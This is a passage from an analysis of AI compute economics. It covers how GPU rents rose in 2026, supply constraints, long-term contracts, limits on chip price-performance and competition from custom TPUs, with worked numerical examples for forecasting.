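Higher spending can't increase supply much in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity in 2025. Little capacity is left for them to take from other industries, so further growth requires new production lines.

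The 2026 rise in rents fits this pattern. GPU-hour prices had risen roughly 30% by May, and You considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, this comes to $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, more than twice the one-year H100 rent in April. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but You thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

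A lower price can also raise total spending. If compute becomes a third cheaper and customers respond by using twice as much, they spend a third more in total. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) gives this effect, the Jevons paradox, as the reason total spending on AI keeps climbing while computing costs fall.

So the relationship can go either way. A surge in demand raises spending and reduces what each dollar buys, whereas a better chip lets each dollar buy more and may also attract more spending. This matters for forecasts that draw price and spending at random in a simulation. Let σ be the standard deviation of each quantity's logarithm and ρ the correlation between spending and operations per dollar:

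σ²(compute) = σ²(spending) + σ²(operations per dollar) + 2ρ × σ(spending) × σ(operations per dollar)

Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 4 for spending and 1.5 for operations per dollar. If the two are independent, one standard deviation for compute is a factor of 4.2. If surges in demand dominate and their correlation ρ is −0.5, the factor falls to 3.4. If better chips dominate and ρ is +0.5, it rises to 5.1.

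### New supply and long contracts

High prices also encourage companies to build more capacity, which limits how long a shortage can keep prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a shortage should affect a one-year forecast more than a four-year one.

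Investment may not catch up that quickly. The same newsletter estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, although it warns that the two are hard to compare directly. Not all capital spending adds compute soon, either. According to Axios, some of the nearly $700 billion hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026 pays for maintenance and for future leases and power contracts.

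Companies also need to finance the construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on savings and outside money. But Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic's expansion to argue in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

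Current rental prices also affect the largest laboratories less than they affect small customers. Google and Meta own most of their chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how much capacity one company has tried to secure.

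The faster a laboratory grows, the less its existing contracts protect it from rising GPU rents. Suppose it pays $2.00 per GPU-hour on existing contracts, and the rent on new ones rises to $2.80. If its fleet grows by 50%, two-thirds of its GPUs remain on the old terms and its average rent rises by 13%. If its fleet quadruples, only a quarter of its GPUs remain on the old terms and its average rent rises by 30%. A laboratory growing that fast avoids most of the increase only if it has already fixed the price of the capacity it will add.

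### How long the price can keep falling

Shortages are temporary, but physical limits could permanently slow the fall in price. *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) cites a limit of a 20- to 100-fold increase in transistor density. If density doubled every 2.9 years from 2022, in line with Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for AI chips, it would reach that limit between about 2035 and 2041. This would affect a forecast that runs to 2050 but not a four-year forecast.

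Cost may become a problem sooner. Doubling every 2.9 years means growing 27% a year, while launch prices of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have risen 15% a year, so transistors per dollar would have grown only about 10% a year. The two rates come from different samples, but they suggest that smaller transistors alone can't sustain price-performance growth of 33% or more. The rest has to come from better designs, shorter number formats or lower margins.

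In November 2026, Epoch AI judged that developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter number formats by 2025, as common formats went from 32 bits to 8 or 4. It also reports that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did six years earlier, or growth of 60% a year. Comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed gives a similar figure. Using 16-bit speeds for both, the gain is about eightfold, or 41% a year.

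A developer that moves its training from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could gain at most another factor of two in operations per dollar. Spread over four years, that would add 19% a year to growth, and then the gain would stop. If price-performance grew by 49% a year for two years and by 20% a year for the next two, it would rise 3.2-fold over the four years, roughly what the 2.46-year doubling time gives. Growth of 49% in all four years would raise it about fivefold.

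Competition from custom chips could instead lower the price of compute. At the price Google pays, its TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

If half of all spending went to chips as good as the TPU v6e at Google's cost, and the rest to NVIDIA's late-2025 mix, average performance per dollar would be 1.7 times its late-2025 level, a one-time gain equal to about 16 months of progress at the 49% trend. If buyers other than Google had to pay a margin like NVIDIA's, average performance per dollar would be 1.2 times its late-2025 level, a gain of about 5 months. A cut in NVIDIA's margin would add to either gain.
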